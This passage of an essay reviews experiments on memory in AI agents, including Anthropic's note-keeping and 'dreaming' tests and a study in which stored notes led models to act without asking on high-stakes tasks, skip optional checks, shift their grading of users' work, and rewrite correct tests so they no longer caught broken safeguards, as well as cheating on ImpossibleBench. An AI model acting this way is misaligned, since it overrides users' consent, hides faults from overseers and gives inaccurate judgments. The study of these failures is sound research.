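After the audit, a gain on factual questions of a familiar type is still plausible, though the Bamboogle result is the most doubtful. The audit doesn't establish a gain on problems outside the models' training. A stronger test would use questions about events that happened after both models' training ended. Every run would search the same set of pages, and none of those pages would contain copies of the questions.

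## What long runs and deployed memory systems show

Most of the experiments described so far use short tasks, and many use models that their developers have since replaced. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) covers longer runs and newer models. In one experiment an agent plays a video game for about ten thousand steps, and several use Claude models released this year. But Anthropic is testing models it makes and a memory system it sells, and only some of the tests have a matched run without memory.

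### Notes for the database task

The best-controlled of these experiments uses the database task from *Continual Learning Bench*. Each question starts a new session, and only a folder of notes carries over. After answering, the agent sees the correct answer and can write a note. The table shows average rewards for three models, taken from *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기* (박정환, 2026), a Korean summary of the research. The last column is the normalized gain, with 1 as the maximum reward.

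| Model | No memory | With memory | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.655 | 0.838 | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.644 | 0.833 | 53% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.564 | about 0.82 | about 60% |

These gains are well above the 36% that GPT-5.4 reached on this task with Mem0, though the harness also differed. Since all the questions concern one database, the gains mostly measure recall.

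The models also kept very different notes. According to 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好* (2026), Sonnet 4.6 left scattered files of untested guesses about why its answers were wrong. Opus 4.7 merged its notes into one reference document and marked which facts it had checked. Opus 5 was the first to turn most of its mistakes into tested rules, and it stored the evidence with them.

Sonnet 4.6 struggled partly because it read its notes before fewer than half of its answers. When Anthropic told it to read them first and test its guesses, its score nearly doubled. Sonnet 5 read its notes first about nine times in ten without being told. More detailed rules could lower scores. When Anthropic told Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 to record only failures, both lost most of their gain from memory, probably because correct answers also show how the database works.

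### Ten thousand steps of Pokémon Red

In the longest experiment, Claude models played the 1996 video game Pokémon Red and could keep notes in a folder. Players find routes, win battles and earn eight badges that mark their progress. 机器之心 compares two models after about ten thousand steps.

Sonnet 3.7 wrote a file for every battle, item and character it encountered. It had 413 files in 225 folders and had earned one badge in the game. Its records kept going out of date as the game changed, and it spent more and more time managing them. At one point it started a fourth set of main folders, and over the next 17 steps it created six files, deleted nine and made no moves in the game.

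Fable 5 had four badges. It kept its notes in nine files across two folders, plus a top-level file with its current goals and plans. It recorded routes, plans and rules, and left out facts that the game shows on screen, such as the player's money and position. Opus 5.5 kept similarly brief notes and finished the game.

Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, concludes from this comparison that agents should store what is hard to rediscover. The advice is sensible, but the comparison is weak evidence for it, because Fable 5 is a much stronger model than Sonnet 3.7 and would probably have got further with any notes. To measure what the notes contributed, Anthropic would have to run Fable 5 with an empty folder, or give Sonnet 3.7 the notes that Fable 5 wrote.

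Some of the rules may also be wrong. After seven failed attempts to catch a common Pokémon, Fable 5 changed the timing of its button presses, succeeded, and saved the new timing as a rule. Catching a Pokémon depends partly on chance, so the next attempt might have worked with the old timing too.

The runs also show progress only within a single game, and the published accounts don't describe testing the notes in a different game. Pokémon Red isn't outside the models' pretraining data either, since people have written guides to it for decades.

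### Dreaming

An agent has to choose what to record before it is clear what will matter, and it may record something false. Anthropic's remedy, which it calls dreaming, is to have the agent reread its transcripts between sessions, check its notes against them, and correct or reorganize the notes. Anthropic compares this to the replay of memories during sleep, as described in the theory of complementary learning systems.

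In one Pokémon run, Claude had to cross Mt. Moon, a cave with its entrance in the west and its exit in the east. A one-way drop nearby sends the player back to an earlier road. Claude used a building near the cave as a landmark but recorded it in its memory as being on the wrong side of the mountain. It left the building believing it had already crossed, and fell down the drop. With this note, Claude fell three times, retreated to the previous town, and never reached the next city.

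Anthropic then ran the dreaming process on the same folder. Claude compared the note with the transcript, found the mistake and rewrote the note. With the corrected note, it walked back to the mountain and reached the next city.

This comparison changes the memory and keeps the model and the game the same, so it is more informative than the one between Sonnet 3.7 and Fable 5. But it is a single case, and its error was one that the transcript could expose. It still supports keeping full episodes, because Claude could not have checked the note if the harness had deleted the transcript.

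### A wiki of company documents

Dreaming can also produce a wiki, a set of linked pages on what the agent has learned. Anthropic tested this on about 350,000 files from Stainless, a software company it acquired in May 2026. Opus 5 agents spent up to 128 sessions reading the files, writing pages and checking the pages against the files. Agents in other sessions then answered 25 questions, and Anthropic measured the share of grading criteria that the answers met.

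With the wiki alone, the score rose from 13% after two dreaming sessions to 48% after 128. Search alone scored 53%, and the wiki with search scored 61% while using about 20,000 fewer tokens per question than search alone. If each question were graded right or wrong, that 8-point difference would be two questions out of 25. The token saving doesn't count the tokens used in the 128 sessions, so total use falls only if people ask enough questions.

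The wiki's benefit depended on the task. On 24 questions about mergers, the wiki scored 87% and search scored 73%. More than half of those questions required combining several files. The wiki gave no clear gain on a legal brief whose facts were mostly easy to find in single files. In another case, Claude turned ten documents into a wiki 1.77 times their size instead of condensing them.

In a simulated acquisition, a brief based on the first wiki covered 41 of 57 required facts, or 72%. Claude then reviewed the failures, revised the instructions for building the wiki, and rebuilt it. Coverage rose to 100% (杨, 2026, *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构*). Because the revised instructions were tested on the same task, the perfect score doesn't show how well they would work on another acquisition.

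These document tests show that preparing a body of text in advance can help an agent answer questions about it. They don't involve episodic memory in the strict sense, because the agents were reading other people's documents.

### Reports from companies

An earlier internal Anthropic test on complex web searches is hard to interpret for a different reason. *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that the company's memory tool, combined with context editing, improved performance by 39%. Context editing, which removes old tool results from the prompt, improved it by 29% alone. Adding memory therefore improved performance by about 8% over context editing alone (1.39/1.29). There is no result for memory alone, and the tool may have mainly held findings during one long search.

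Anthropic opened dreaming to outside developers in May 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026). Inventive HQ, a company that blogs about such tools, says that Harvey, a legal AI company that tried dreaming before the launch, reported a roughly sixfold rise in its task completion rate. Since a completion rate can't exceed 100%, the agent must have completed no more than about 17% of its tasks at first. It's unclear from the report whether the later tasks were new or repeats. Notes on an Anthropic talk, posted on jc-aiwiki, attribute a 90% drop in first-pass mistakes by the retailer Rakuten's internal agents to memory, but describe no comparison group.

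Both figures come from customers of the company that sells the system, so neither is independent field evidence. Companies also improve their prompts, switch models and learn which jobs to give an agent, any of which could reduce mistakes over the same months. Lorica recommends comparing the agent with a reset run and tracking accuracy, cost and how often a person has to step in. A company could make this comparison by giving a random half of its sessions an empty memory and could score unfamiliar requests separately.

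### Permission that spreads

In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) show that experience can carry over to tasks where it shouldn't. They tested five Claude models and GPT-5.6. In each experiment, an agent first has an ordinary, harmless interaction and writes a note about it. A fresh session then starts with the note, the raw transcript or no memory (the reset run), and faces a task to which the earlier experience doesn't apply. The harness loads the memory automatically, so poor retrieval can't explain the results.

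The researchers formed the first set of notes from 20 small coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me." Later sessions had high-stakes tasks where looking around would reveal a reason to ask the user before acting. One task was a batch of disability decisions that included the case of a blind man who hadn't sent evidence because the request came in a format he couldn't read.

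The table gives the percentage of sessions in which the agent acted without asking, across 100 such tasks from everyday life.

| Model | No memory | Raw transcript | Own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 34 | 79 |
| Opus 4.7 | 1 | 23 | 58 |
| Sonnet 5 | 11 | 14 | 39 |
| Opus 4.8 | 1 | 17 | 16 |
| Fable 5 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Rates were similar on 100 high-stakes coding tasks, so moving from coding to everyday life hardly weakened the effect. This transfer to a new domain, the top rung of the ladder, is far stronger than most of the useful transfer in the experiments above. The difference probably comes from what the memory contains. An agent can follow "don't ask" anywhere without adapting it, but a method for solving one puzzle has to fit the next one to help.

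The notes also led agents to skip checks that would not have bothered anyone. In another 100 tasks, the user was unavailable and the agent could discover the problem only by running an optional, slower check. With its notes, Sonnet 4.6 skipped this check in 66% of coding sessions, compared with less than 1% without memory.

The agent usually left out the limit even when the user's wording included one. When the user said to prioritize speed "here", only 32 of the 575 notes tied the priority to that task. Those notes raised Sonnet 4.6's rate of unsafe actions to between 51% and 72%. The wording could be to blame in the version where the user said "You don't need to keep asking me", which sets no limit. The researchers had also reminded the agent to keep a note that would help the user in future sessions.

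### Biased judgments and weakened tests

In the second set of experiments, some users described a painful event and asked for kindness, while others said they had been harmed by feedback that missed errors. The agent later judged work that the user claimed to have written. After the requests for kindness, Sonnet 4.6 preferred the user's weaker poem in 55% of pairs, up from 21%, and missed 29% of errors in the user's mathematics, up from 22%. After the complaints about lax feedback, Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%.

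Prompt length probably doesn't explain these opposite shifts, since any extra text should have pushed the judgments in the same direction. The size of the bias varied with the task. The complaints lowered grades for strong olympiad proofs by at most about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 3. The false criticism had a much larger effect, but that test used only 40 arguments.

The third set concerns software tests. The agent first kept notes over ten sessions in which the program was correct and its test was out of date, so updating the test was the right repair. It then worked on 50 programs in which the test was correct and had caught a broken safeguard. One program gave unknown users an administrator's rights. The agent should have left these tests alone and reported the faults.

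In 82% of sessions with its notes, Sonnet 5 changed the test so that it no longer caught the fault, compared with 3% of sessions without memory. The rate rose from 5% to 41% for Opus 4.8 and from 36% to 96% for GPT-5.6. Fable 5's rate with notes was only 5%, although a safety filter ended 39% of those sessions. In most cases the agent rewrote the test to expect the faulty result, so anyone who later fixed the program would see the test fail.

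Each single-model rate comes from 600 sessions but only six sets of notes, so it is less certain than the number of sessions suggests. Opus 4.8 weakened 8% of the tests after five practice repairs, 41% after ten and 18% after fifteen. This variation may be due more to differences among a few notes than to the amount of practice.

Liang and colleagues also used ImpossibleBench, a set of software tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Notes from the same ten repairs raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74% and Sonnet 4.6's by only 4 points. They conclude that stronger Sonnet and Opus models cheat more with memory. Part of the increase arises because unfinished runs were counted as honest and memory changed how many runs finished. Opus 4.7's cheating rate rose by 19 points across all runs, but only from 88% to 95% among finished runs. Fable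 5's rate barely changed across all runs, but rose from 22% to 34% among finished runs.

### Errors in writing a memory and errors in using it

Liang and colleagues define the two kinds of error by scope. The scope of the original interaction H, written sc(H), is the set of situations in which its lesson is warranted. The scope of the memory m, written sc(m), is the set of situations the memory claims to cover. If sc(m) includes situations outside sc(H), the agent made an error when it wrote the memory. If the agent acts on the memory in a situation outside both scopes, it made an error when it used the memory.

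Suppose acting without asking is right only in situation c₀, a routine clean-up. An agent does no harm if it exactly follows a note that records both the action and c₀. If the note omits c₀, the same agent acts wrongly in every other situation, so its rate of harmful actions is the probability that the situation isn't c₀. The invented sales lesson also lost a condition, but here the loss can happen the first time the agent writes the note.

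Errors were very common when agents wrote notes to memory. Using a model as judge, the researchers rated 93% of 599 permission notes as broader than the user's instruction. In one, Sonnet 4.6 recorded that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions."

Raw transcripts preserve everything the user said and the context, so errors made with them come from how the agent uses its memory. Transcripts still raised Sonnet 4.6's rate of unsafe actions on everyday-life tasks from near zero to 34%, and they did as much harm as notes for Opus 4.8. On 47 tasks in which the agent applied a batch of decisions already marked as reviewed, Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely about 83% of the time with either transcripts or notes.

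Broader wording is probably not the only reason for the rest of the harm from Sonnet 4.6's notes, which was 45 points in everyday life. A short note phrased as a rule may also have more influence than a long conversation. Notes that the judge rated as fairly narrow still led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, versus 86% for the broadest. GPT-5.6 wrote a standing rule in only 15% of its permission notes, compared with 69% to 94% for the Claude models, yet its notes also made it act unsafely more often.

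The study isn't fully independent of Anthropic, though its results are unfavorable to Anthropic's models. Its lead author did the work in an Anthropic fellowship, and another author, Andrew Lampinen, works there and also led *Latent learning*. The researchers designed the high-stakes tasks to expose this failure, so the rates don't show how often it would happen in ordinary use.

Other benchmarks find related problems. In *MemTrapBench* (2026), a conversation of 18 to 40 turns establishes a habit or belief, and a final question changes the conditions. One question asks for 24 from the numbers 8, 2, 2 and 0. Without memory, the model finds 8 × ((2 + 2) − 0!), but with memory of an earlier approach it misses the factorial. *The Compliance Trap* (2026) tests agents on websites, using memories from a different task on the same site as a control. On long tasks, agents adopted conflicting advice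 25 to 41 percentage points more often than helpful advice. The helpful memories often recommended what the agents would have done anyway, so this gap doesn't mean that they preferred bad advice.

Dreaming might correct some errors made when writing a memory, because the agent could compare a broad rule with the conversation it came from and restore the missing condition. It would help less with errors made when using a memory, since an agent can apply even an accurate transcript too broadly.
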